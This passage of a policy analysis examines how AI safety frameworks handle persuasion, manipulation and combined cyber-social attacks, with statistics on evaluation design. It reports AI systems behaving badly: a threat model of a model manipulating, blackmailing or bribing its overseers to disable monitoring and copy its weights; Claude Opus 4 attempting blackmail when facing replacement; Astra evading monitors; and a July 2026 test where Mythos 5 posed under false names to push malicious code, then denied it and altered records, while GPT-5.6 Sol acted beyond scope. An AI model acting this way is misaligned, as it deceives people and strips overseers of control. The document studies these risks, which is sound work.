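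Fraud seems to meet the last criterion, because each victim feels the loss at once and often never recovers the money. But the total loss builds up over months, which gives banks time to delay suspicious transfers and the police time to warn the public. This is probably the best reason for leaving fraud out of a framework meant for catastrophes. A good developer would still want to know how well its model can defraud people, but it could reasonably treat such fraud as a serious but ordinary crime.

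Neither of OpenAI's two documents mentions fraud where it discusses persuasion or manipulation. OpenAI does test how its models respond to requests for help with fraud, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles these requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That result concerns the model's willingness to help, not its skill at deceiving a victim.

### An AI that manipulates the people overseeing it

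The third case has the clearest route to mass deaths but is also the most speculative. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) considers a model that works inside the company that built it and pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Whatever the goal is, the company's restrictions are likely to get in its way, so the model has a reason to escape them. One way would be to copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server. To do so, it could look for a flaw in the company's software or find an employee who has access.

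In their slower scenario, the model does safety research and earns trust by being useful. It then asks for wider access to speed up the work. When researchers hesitate to switch off a monitoring system, it points to its good record and to the suffering that delay might cause. It uses what it has learned about each person's motives to gather supporters who sincerely believe they are helping safety. Eventually it convinces them to give it its own weights for a safety evaluation, which lets it copy or alter the weights without exploiting any technical flaw.

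The model might take a quicker route by blackmailing an employee, offering a future reward as a bribe, or persuading someone that it can suffer and deserves its freedom. Dassanayake and colleagues call all of these manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues would class serious blackmail as coercion, so the threat model is wider than manipulation in the usual sense.

The argument holds only if a model would try to manipulate people, it would succeed, and the result could be catastrophic. On the first condition, the paper cites Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement. This is evidence that a model may try manipulation in a situation that testers designed, but it is little evidence of whether a real engineer would give in.

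The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the model would succeed. The paper concedes that the models of 2025 probably could not sustain a campaign of this kind, and it relies largely on studies in which models persuaded volunteers in conversation. An employee with access to weights may be harder to persuade than a volunteer, because they have colleagues, security training and a career to lose. OpenAI's listed controls on access to weights also include approval by more than one person, so a model might have to persuade several people without any of them reporting it. However, the model would have months to work and could talk to staff throughout the company, and its attempts might look exactly like helpful advice.

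After escaping, the model in the paper's scenario copies itself across the internet, gathers resources, and might then cause a catastrophe by pursuing biological weapons or cyberattacks. Persuasion contributes only indirectly to most of the deaths, which a sceptic could give as a reason to test only the other capabilities. OpenAI, however, accepts an indirect route of this kind for cyber. One of its reasons for tracking cyber capability is that a model able to act on its own and bypass OpenAI's sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to control every other risk. A model that persuades an employee to switch off the monitoring could compromise that control in the same way.

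If the model escapes, the harm could easily be irremediable, since nobody can recall copied weights. Even before an escape, as the paper points out, a company can patch a software flaw more easily than it can reverse a change in its safety staff's values. Mowshowitz's objection is most convincing here, because the people who would have to undo the damage are the ones the model has persuaded.

OpenAI's framework does touch on this case under other names. Its second, lower priority level, called Research Categories, includes long-range autonomy, which covers a model's ability to carry out a long attack by itself, including successful social engineering "when needed". Another category covers undermining safeguards, including by deception. In both, influence over people is one part of a broader capability that OpenAI wants to understand.

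### Cyberattacks under the same criteria

Cyberattacks at the Critical level clearly meet the criteria, and they could cause deaths within hours. OpenAI defines that level partly as finding and developing attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. It says that using this capability against military or industrial systems could lead to catastrophe.

The High level less clearly meets the criteria. A model reaches it by removing bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations. OpenAI says that greater automation and a larger volume of *existing* cyberattacks may upset the balance between attackers and defenders, but it doesn't estimate the deaths or financial cost. Ordinary cyberattacks are also not new, and defenders can often patch the software and restore the data. The High level qualifies mainly because scale and cost are among the criteria,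 and because the harm from many separate attacks adds up.

On that reading, a model that removed the bottlenecks to large-scale fraud would have a similar claim to count as a severe risk. The best counterargument is that cyberattacks could do more damage at the extreme. The skills that let a model attack a thousand small businesses could, if they improved, let it attack a power grid, whereas romance scams don't scale up to a single disaster of that kind. This difference justifies putting cyber first, but not excluding fraud entirely. It also doesn't address the case of the manipulated overseers, which has an extreme of its own.

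Events have also borne out the priority given to cyber. OpenAI judged Astra to be its first model at the Critical level. After the Hugging Face breach and the early signs about Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Having a tracked category with a defined threshold helped bring about these measures within weeks, but the framework has no threshold for persuasion that could prompt similar action.

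### The circularity in "measurable"

Requiring a risk to be measurable before tracking it is reasonable, since a promise to act at a threshold means little if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. But this requirement can also keep a risk hard to measure. OpenAI develops tests for its tracked categories, runs them on each model the framework covers, publishes results for major releases, and may bring in outside testers. A risk left untracked because it lacks good tests gets none of this, so its tests are likely to stay poor and it will again look impossible to measure at the next review.

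OpenAI can reply that its Research Categories exist for this situation, but it did not make persuasion one of them. The categories cover capabilities that fall short of the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm, including some that need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. For these capabilities, OpenAI commits to improving the threat models and the science of measurement, and to sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. These commitments would break the circle for persuasion if they applied to it.

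The five OpenAI did choose are long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards, autonomous replication, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), and nuclear and radiological threats. The last is a useful comparison with manipulation because OpenAI kept it even though it is very hard for the company to measure. OpenAI says that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

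Leaving persuasion out suggests that OpenAI either saw no potential for severe harm from it or wanted to address it elsewhere. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2023 warning about controlling nation-states. The second fits OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which assigns persuasion to the Model Spec (OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI says it continues to study how persuasive its models are, but it did not commit to turning that work into rigorous tests, as it did for Research Categories.

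Other organisations can break the circle. Google DeepMind set a provisional threshold despite the same immature science. Persuasion may also be hard to measure for reasons that more money would not remove. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an anonymous AI safety researcher called the removal of persuasion reasonable for roughly this reason, saying the risk is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. So the circularity is a reason not to treat the shortage of tests as evidence that the risk is small, but it is not a reason to think the risk is large.

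### Monitoring and society-level remedies

OpenAI argues that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions from society as a whole. It sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that develops a standard for recording where images, video and other media come from, and has supported state laws on the subject in Florida and California. It prohibits using its products to manipulate political views and investigates influence operations that use them.

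This plan is sensible for influence operations. A campaign to sway a country needs many accounts and messages, which investigators can detect, and a developer learns more from real campaigns than from an artificial test. Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI appeared to be moving persuasion from its core risks to regulation or to its own usage rules, and that the persuasive power of AI in politics was "still a contested issue".

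Others were harsher. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, objected that the decision ignores context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, to people who understand little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. Radsch makes a good point about who gets hurt, but it doesn't show that the harm reaches OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and is better read as an objection to having only one threshold.

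The remedies also leave gaps. A label on a video doesn't help someone who already knows she is talking to a chatbot. OpenAI can monitor accounts on its own service, but not a copy of a model running on someone else's computer. Mowshowitz agrees that society should handle much of the ordinary persuasion risk, but he argues that no society-level response could cope with a model at the old Critical level, and that even at the High level, OpenAI should not leave the problem to others.

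Monitoring is least reassuring when the model is the manipulator. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, though OpenAI saw this mainly in tests that told Astra to evade them. Human staff also have to act on what the monitors flag, and in the scenario Dassanayake and colleagues describe, the model is trying to persuade those staff.

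## Attacks that combine software exploits with deceiving people

Safety frameworks put cyberattacks and manipulation in separate categories, but intruders often combine them, as in the payroll email described earlier. Other attacks need someone to approve a payment, read out a login code or accept a software change. Cyber tests of AI models usually include no such person, so it matters how often real attackers depend on one.

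### How often intrusions begin with a deceived person

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches from October 2024 to November 2025. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes figures from the intrusions it investigated in 2025. Kutscher (2026) reports the overall results in *M-Trends 2026*, and SecurityWeek reports those for attacks on cloud services. In the table, deceiving a person means phishing (posing as a trusted sender or caller) or pretexting (winning trust with an invented story).

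| Source | Cases | Began by deceiving a person | Began with a software flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | All breaches | 22% | 31% |
| Verizon | Finance and insurance | 20% (phishing only) | 22% |
| Verizon | Manufacturing | 13% (phishing only) | 38% |
| Kutscher | All Mandiant intrusions | 17% | 32% |
| SecurityWeek | Mandiant's cloud cases | 38% | 6% |

Overall, attackers most often get in through software flaws, which is a good reason to test for technical exploits first. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, from the team that handles cyber incidents for EU institutions, attributes seven of the year's nine significant incidents to software vulnerabilities. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that attackers had used a vulnerability in 60.4% of unauthorised access cases.

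The ENISA figure is less reliable than it looks. Hinton (2026), in *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026 Separates Volume From Impact*, points out that the agency could identify how attackers got in for only 5.2% of those cases, or about 170 incidents by his calculation. He suspects that this small group over-represents software flaws, because an exploit leaves traces that investigators can identify, while the use of a stolen password can be much harder to reconstruct.

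The shares also change sharply from one quarter to the next. In Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q3 2025* (2025), attackers had exploited public-facing software in over 60% of the security firm's cases, up from under 10% the quarter before, largely because of one wave of attacks on Microsoft SharePoint. In the firm's *IR Trends Q2 2026* (2026), attackers had got in through phishing in over half of cases. Testing priorities based on a single quarter's figures would therefore have reversed within a year.

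Counting only the first step of an attack misses some of the deception. Mandiant attributes 10% of intrusions, and 30% of those involving ransomware, to a "prior compromise", which can mean that one gang broke in and handed its access to another. Some of the gangs that break in first use ClickFix, which tricks people into running a harmful command themselves. Verizon attributes 13% of breaches to abused login details, and some of those victims may have given their passwords away earlier. Verizon also reports a "human element" in 62% of breaches, but that figure includes ordinary mistakes, so it is a poor measure of deception.

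Deception is also moving from email to live conversation. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that email phishing fell from 14% of intrusions to 6% in a year, while voice phishing rose to 11%. Some groups target IT help desks to get past multi-factor authentication. Automated filters are much worse at stopping a live exchange than an email. In phishing simulations reported by Verizon, the typical success rate was 40% higher by voice and text message than by email.

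This shift matters for AI because deceiving someone live used to require a skilled caller for each victim. But Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

### Cyber tests without people

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, they test skills such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does). For longer attacks, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that mimic real systems (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). In one July 2026 test described by OpenAI (2026), a model had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Simulated networks like these usually have no staff for a model to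 deceive.

An evaluator who leaves people out of a test still makes an assumption about them. An evaluator who gives the model a stolen password at the start is assuming that the deception always works. If the evaluator provides neither a password nor any staff to deceive, a plan that relies on deception will fail. Assuming that deception works is cautious and often sensible, since criminals can already find people to deceive and the evaluator wants to know what the model adds. But a model that became far better at deceiving people would get the same score on such a test.

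OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework mentions social engineering only under long-range autonomy, the research category for long attacks that a model carries out without human direction. The category therefore excludes phishing campaigns in which a criminal directs the model.

OpenAI's cyber category might cover deceiving an employee, because the High level includes automating cyber operations "end-to-end", and an operation could begin that way. But neither cyber threshold mentions a human step. Long-range autonomy has no threshold of its own. OpenAI's proposed response to it is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model reaches High or Critical in any other category.

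In such a report, OpenAI can argue that a model is safe because it could not carry out the attack alone, citing tests of long-range autonomy as evidence. This argument also requires testing whether the model can deceive people, because a model that cannot break into a server may still be able to persuade an administrator to let it in.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI ran the test with three simulated environments as part of a comparison between an existing cyber range and a new one. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure the models' full capabilities, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the test system and stopped all the runs within about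 an hour.

Staff then found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the other two in a single run.

The most serious sequence involved a real open-source project, which Mythos 5 seems to have mistaken for part of the task. Willison (2026), a software developer who quotes AISI's technical report at length, describes how the model submitted malicious code and then tried to get it accepted. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, and wrote to them under false names. It also created a second identity to vouch for the code while posing as an independent reviewer. After someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the model denied it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and considered returning under a new name.

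A maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of it had opened it in an isolated environment made for that purpose, and this briefly gave the agent access to the environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

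The institute attached several caveats to its account:

- It saw only a few such events, under unusual conditions, and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere.
- It is unsure when, or whether, the model understood that the people were real.
- In some runs it had misconfigured the task, so that the model wrongly believed it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. In other runs, though, the model misbehaved even with the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.
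- Nobody had told the models to avoid social engineering. The institute had not thought this clearly necessary for models with alignment training.
- The models did not break out of their sandbox, since AISI had given them internet access on purpose.

OpenAI replied on 4 August that the test conditions did not reflect ordinary use of its models. It said that GPT-5.6 Sol had reused an access credential that another lab's agent had left in public, registered accounts with outside services, and made a server in the test environment reachable from the internet. As OpenAI describes them, none of these actions involved deceiving a person. The company promised to review how it and outside testers agree on internet access and on lowering safeguards.

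CRN's *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* includes Anthropic's reply. The company could not confirm the technical details, pointed out that the test used the open internet with standard cyber safeguards disabled, and called for stronger shared standards for test environments.

Experts disagreed about how alarming this was. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more worried because agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes when they look useful.

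Mitchell's point explains the hacking better than the fake reviewer. AISI had asked for an attack on a simulated network, and the model moved on to real people without anyone suggesting it. That is some evidence of a propensity to deceive, though the conditions were very permissive. It is much weaker evidence about ability, because the model tried to deceive a few people connected with one project and failed. To measure the ability properly, AISI would have to repeat the attempt on people who had consented to take part.

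The range could not have measured the deception either, since the goal was to capture a flag on a simulated machine. The institute discovered it because its general security monitoring picked up the network traffic.

Other incidents from the same period were mainly technical. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, and one of Meta's models, accidentally connected to the internet during a test, exploited a vulnerability at another company. AISI said it had never before seen attempts to socially engineer real people. So the incident is a reason to add people to cyber tests, but not to move effort away from technical exploits.

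### What the human step does to the odds

Suppose an attack has three technical steps and one human step, and all four must succeed. If the model completes each technical step 90% of the time, it completes all three in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of attempts. Evaluators would measure this success rate in a test that contains only machines.

If the technical steps succeed 72.9% of the time and the deception works 5% of the time, the whole attack succeeds in 0.729 × 0.05, or 3.6%, of attempts. If the deception works 50% of the time, the attack succeeds in 36%. A test of only the technical steps gives the same score in both cases, even though the real success rate differs tenfold. All these percentages are invented. Phishing trials on people can narrow the range of success rates for the deception, but only for particular messages and audiences.

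Better technical skills would not close this gap. If the model completed each technical step 99% of the time, the lower estimate would rise only from 3.6% to 4.9%. If the model instead succeeded at deceiving people 10% of the time rather than 5%, the estimate would double.

An attacker can also try many people, so a model that fails with 19 people out of 20 could still be dangerous. If each of 100 people has a 5% chance of being deceived, and their responses are independent, the chance that all of them resist is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, which leaves the attacker about a 99% chance of deceiving at least one. With 14 people, the attacker's odds are slightly better than even.

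Independence is a strong assumption, however. Suppose that at one company in ten, staff fall for a message half the time, while at the other nine a filter blocks it for everyone. The average success rate is still 5% per person. But an attacker who picks one company at random and writes to 100 of its employees has only about a 10% chance of deceiving anyone, because nine of the ten companies would block all 100 messages.

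People also warn each other. If an attacker approaches targets one at a time, and each has a 5% chance of being deceived and a 10% chance of raising an alarm that ends the campaign, the attacker will deceive someone before the alarm only about one time in three, no matter how many targets there are. In the July incident, the public warning gave anyone who read it a reason to distrust the next message supporting the code.

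Some kinds of dependence between attempts help the attacker instead. A model that learns from each refusal may be more likely to deceive the next person, and one that contacts everyone at once may succeed before a warning spreads.

Many important decisions involve fewer than a hundred people. The project that Mythos 5 targeted had two maintainers. If either could have accepted the code alone, and each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the model would have had just under a 10% chance of getting it accepted. The model could try other projects, but each would bring new maintainers and another chance of someone noticing.

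With many targets, the technical steps can become the main obstacle. Suppose 100 employees of one company all use the same software, so the three technical steps work against either all of them or none. If the employees' responses are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 72% of the time, which is almost exactly the success rate in the machine-only test. The technical score is therefore a good guide to the danger of a mass campaign of this kind, but a poor one when the attack depends on one person, such as a maintainer, a finance director or an engineer with access to a model's weights.

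## Why a successful exploit is easier to measure than a manipulated person

An evaluator who wants to include the human step of an attack in a test needs to know how often the model deceives people. Software can measure a model's success rate at breaking into machines, often overnight, but measuring deception takes volunteers, a comparison group and several decisions about what counts as success.

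### One test of each kind

In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to break into a computer system and find the flag. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used 71 such tasks from AISI. A program checks whether the model has found the right flag and scores the attempt one or zero. Each model gets five attempts at each task, or 355 in all. Because the target is software, the evaluator can restore it after every attempt, run many copies at once and use the same tasks on the next model.

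A program can score longer attacks too. Taking over The Last Ones, a company network simulated by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The software records how many steps the model completes. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model was the first to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. AISI has since tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, ten times each on the same network.

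These exploit tests don't need a control group. No one gets into a simulated company's database without attacking it, so the success rate without the model is zero, and one success shows the model can carry out the attack. But people change their minds, sign petitions and give money without any help from a model, so an evaluator testing manipulation has to estimate how many would have done so anyway.

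The public policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues show how much work measuring manipulation takes. They recruited volunteers through crd-working platforms and asked each for an opinion on an assigned policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then turned over six cards that all argued for the same side. The others had at least five exchanges with a model that argued for one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques with half of these people, and gave it the same kind of goal with the rest but told it not to deceive anyone.

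Everyone then gave a second rating. The researchers asked whether they would sign a petition, and whether they would give up part of a guaranteed bonus ($3 in the United States) to support a civic organisation. The organisation did not exist, and the researchers forbade participants to leave the browser window so that they could not look it up. The session ended with a video and a written explanation of what had really happened, and a compulsory quiz to check that people had understood. An ethics committee supervised the work.

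The researchers also had to decide what counted as a changed mind. They counted someone who started out opposed to the model's side as a "flip" if that person crossed the midpoint of the scale. A move from 49 to 51 was therefore a success, while a much larger move from 10 to 45 was not. This rule is defensible, but a different one would give a different success rate from the same conversations.

These measures also count honest persuasion, so the researchers used a model judge to look for manipulative replies and checked it against 5,401 human annotations. They had validated the judge only on public policy, so they did not use it in the finance and health experiments.

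### How many people a test needs

Suppose 10% of the control group donate, and the evaluator wants to know whether talking to a model raises that to 15%. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, which has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The term in square brackets measures the random variation in the two groups' yes-or-no answers.

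The first factor is about 7.85. For 10% against 15%, the brackets come to 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175, and the squared difference is 0.0025. This gives 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025 = 87, and 7.85 × 87 is about 683 people per group. For 10% against 12%, the same steps give 0.1956 ÷ 0.0004 = 489, or about 3,840 people per group. The required number grows quickly as the difference shrinks because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

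The table assumes that each volunteer costs $10, including pay, bonus and platform fees. This is an illustrative figure and leaves out staff time.

| Success rate with the model, against 10% without | People per group | People in both groups | Cost at $10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 197 | 394 | $3,940 |
| 15% | 683 | 1,366 | $13,660 |
| 12% | about 3,840 | about 7,680 | about $77,000 |
| 11% | about 14,750 | about 29,500 | about $295,000 |

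Published tests can detect only fairly large differences by this standard. In the test of Gemini 3 Pro described earlier, 421 people talked to a model. If Google DeepMind split them evenly between Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, it had about 210 per model, enough to reliably tell a 10% success rate from one just under 20%. The nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues averaged about 370 people per condition, enough to tell 10% from 17%. Pooling the three countries would make smaller differences detectable but hide any variation between countries.

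An evaluator can test fewer people by comparing average ratings on the 0–100 scale instead of yes-or-no outcomes. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points (again an invented figure), detecting an average difference of 5 points takes about 393 people per group, and fewer if the analysis adjusts for each person's first rating. But a five-point change in a rating is further from real harm than giving away money, so ratings are a less informative measure.

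If each of the 355 attempts at AISI's tasks counts as an independent trial, they are also too few to tell a 10% rate from a 15% rate. Small samples have been enough for cyber evaluators partly because the changes were so large. Before April 2025 no model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Evaluators who need more precision can run the programs again.

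### Cost, time and release schedules

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, 355 attempts would cost about $3,550. Paying a volunteer may therefore cost about as much as running one attempt at a cyber task, and a company that trains frontier models can afford even the $77,000 study in the table. Payments to volunteers are therefore a poor explanation for the shortage of manipulation tests.

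A better explanation is that studies with people take longer. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers can finish mostly automated comparisons within days, and that tests of a specific bottleneck take from a few days to a couple of weeks. It calls studies that compare people with and without a model "extremely resource intensive" and suggests running them periodically, not for every release. An online persuasion study is less demanding than the laboratory trials the Forum mainly has in mind, because recruitment can be quick. But researchers still have to write the materials, get ethical approval, adapt the study for each country and check the scoring.

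Frequent model releases leave little time for such studies. McFadyen and colleagues list the release dates of twelve models from OpenAI and Anthropic between April 2025 and April 2026. Seven were OpenAI's, and five of those came out between November and March. OpenAI would usually have released another model before a two-month study was finished.

Starting earlier creates a different problem, because the developer may still be changing the model. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview. The first failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the second succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI could rerun its test on the newer version, whereas a team that had just finished a study with a thousand volunteers would have to recruit another thousand to repeat it.

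When OpenAI changed its methods in April 2025, one reason it gave was that "more frequent deployments require scalable evaluations". Its framework describes these as automated tests that approximate whether a model has crossed a threshold, and every model the framework covers goes through them. Slower "deep dives", such as work with outside experts or studies in a biology laboratory, check whether the automated results are right.

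A capture-the-flag suite works well as a scalable evaluation, and a study with volunteers could serve as a deep dive. So OpenAI's need for speed is a good reason not to run a large human study at every release, but it doesn't rule out a yearly one. Finding an automated test of manipulation that the yearly study could validate would be harder.

Google DeepMind has shown that regular human studies are possible. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk on the company's tests, Phuong (2024) described capture-the-flag tasks and studies in which a model tried to win volunteers' trust, deceive them or argue them into acting against their own interests. She reported results for two Gemini models released two or three months apart, with some persuasion scores up by 10%. She also said that none of the company's tests, including those for cyber, was yet hard enough to justify drastic action, so methods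 were immature in other areas besides manipulation.

### Problems that more volunteers do not solve

How persuasive a model appears can depend on what the control group does. Suppose 10% of people would sign a petition after reading nothing, 20% after reading information cards and 22% after talking to a model. The model more than doubles the rate compared with reading nothing, but adds only two percentage points compared with the cards. Akbulut and colleagues found that their cards worked unusually well in the health experiments, perhaps because they were written as reviews from a focus group. This may have made the model look weaker in those experiments.

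The UK AI Security Institute compared chatbots with internet search and found almost identical effects on people's political knowledge. If the control group had read nothing, the study would have attributed to chatbots an effect that search engines also have. For fraud, the most useful comparison would be with a competent human swindler, but swindlers are hard to recruit for an experiment.

To find out whether manipulation has a lasting effect, an evaluator has to contact people again, and some won't reply. Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs and actions in the same session as the conversation. If a model raises the donation rate from 10% to 15% on the day, the rate might fall to 12% a month later. To detect this smaller effect, the study needs 3,840 people per group at follow-up instead of 683. If 30% drop out, the evaluator has to start with almost 5,500 per group. Follow-up matters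 less for scams, where one bad decision can be enough, than for politics, where the opinion has to last until election day. Cyber evaluators do not have to follow up, because the theft of a database does not wear off.

Results from one topic or country may not hold in another, so evaluators have to choose which ones to include. Three topics, three countries and three conditions make 27 groups, and at 683 people per group the study would need 18,441 volunteers. Cyber evaluators also need varied tasks, but they can reuse each task on every later model. Volunteers have to be recruited again for each model, and people who have already been debriefed know about the deception.

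The conversations in these experiments were typed and could end after five exchanges. Akbulut and colleagues list audio, video, companionship and romance as subjects for future work. Manipulation seems most worrying in some of these settings, since attackers are already moving to live phone calls and romance scams depend on trust built over weeks. Evaluators can shorten a 20-hour network attack by using faster computers, but they have no equivalent way to find out in an afternoon how three months of daily conversation would affect someone.

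Evaluators can usually tell more easily whether a model is really trying on a cyber task than on a manipulation task. If a model declines a cyber task, the transcript usually shows it. Developers can then test a version that rarely refuses, as OpenAI does for its tracked risks. A model that is reluctant to manipulate may keep talking but argue badly, which looks the same as a lack of skill. In the health experiments, people who talked to the model with no instructions to manipulate were less likely to strengthen their existing view than people who read cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics may have made the model repetitive and less engaging. Removing that training would give a better measure of the model's ability, but would also expose volunteers to a less restrained manipulator.

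### What a cyber score leaves out

A program can check with certainty whether a model has found a flag, but the result doesn't show how the model would do against a real company. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

The score also depends on how much computing the evaluator allows. When AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million, models solved about 8% of its tasks for the first time. An evaluator who sets a low limit may therefore underestimate what a model can do. A suite can also become too easy. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so those tasks can no longer show how much better the next model is.

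These are serious weaknesses, but evaluators know how to reduce them. AISI plans to add defenders, monitoring and harder networks. Capturing a flag is also a small version of the harm itself, because the model has broken into something. Getting a one-dollar donation to an invented charity is much less like stealing a pension or swinging an election.

### Biology is hard to measure too

Developers do serious testing of biological risk even though it is hard to measure. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but they don't show whether a novice could do the laboratory work. To find out, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). All could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,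 without their safety filters.

The participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had to work out for themselves how to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a stand-in virus. In the group with models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group with only the internet. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

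The trial had the same statistical problem as a manipulation study. Before it began, the researchers expected success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, so they calculated that about 75 people per group would be enough. The tasks were much harder than expected, and detecting even a doubling from 6.6% would have required about 318 people per group by the formula above. The researchers also gave participants new models that OpenAI and Anthropic released partway through the trial.

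The trial also tested proxies for a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one continuous project. Other biology studies are further from a real attack. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, and another 47 with technical backgrounds did programming tasks. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virus-recovery protocol compared with people who had only the internet. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that such an advantage in writing may not carry over to laboratory work.

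The laboratory biology trial was probably more demanding than the largest manipulation study. Its participants attended an average of 37 sessions each, or more than 22,000 hours in total. If each of the 10,101 volunteers in the manipulation experiments spent half an hour, the total was about 5,000 hours. Yet the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the leading developers, helped fund the biology trial.

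Biology tests do have some advantages over manipulation tests. Instruments can count living cells and check a DNA sequence against the intended one, so nobody has to judge whether the participant succeeded. A procedure that works in Boston should also work in Delhi, whereas an argument may not. Most importantly, experts can say which step towards a weapon each laboratory task represents, so developers can learn something about a known obstacle even from an ambiguous result.

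The difficulty of measurement helps explain why developers test cyber capabilities more often than manipulation, but it is a weaker explanation for why so many have no manipulation threshold at all. In biology, developers combine cheap tests with occasional human trials, and they accept noisy results because they think the possible harm is enormous. They could do the same for manipulation. Most have not, which suggests that they see the risk as less severe or would not know what to do with the results. The second reason is the stronger defence, because a study of 10,000 people can establish that a model wins more donations than a set of cards without establishing whether the model is safe to release.

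## What experiments on people have found

Google DeepMind's early tests on volunteers, which Phuong described in 2024, began with Gemini 1.0. Later experiments are much larger and compare the model with an alternative, such as a set of cards, a harmless chatbot or a professional fundraiser. Most measure persuasion of any kind, honest or not. Fewer test whether a model can mislead people or steer them towards a choice that is bad for them.

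### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three topics and three countries. All nine followed the pattern of the public policy experiments described earlier. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India.

The other topics besides public policy were finance and health. In the finance experiments, people believed they were trying out an investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the United States) between a safe fund and a risky one, both before and after the conversation or the cards. They could then ask to see a financial adviser, and either keep a small bonus or stake it on their own strategy, which might double or halve it. In the health experiments, people chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and one gentler. They could then ask to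 consult a health adviser, or give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

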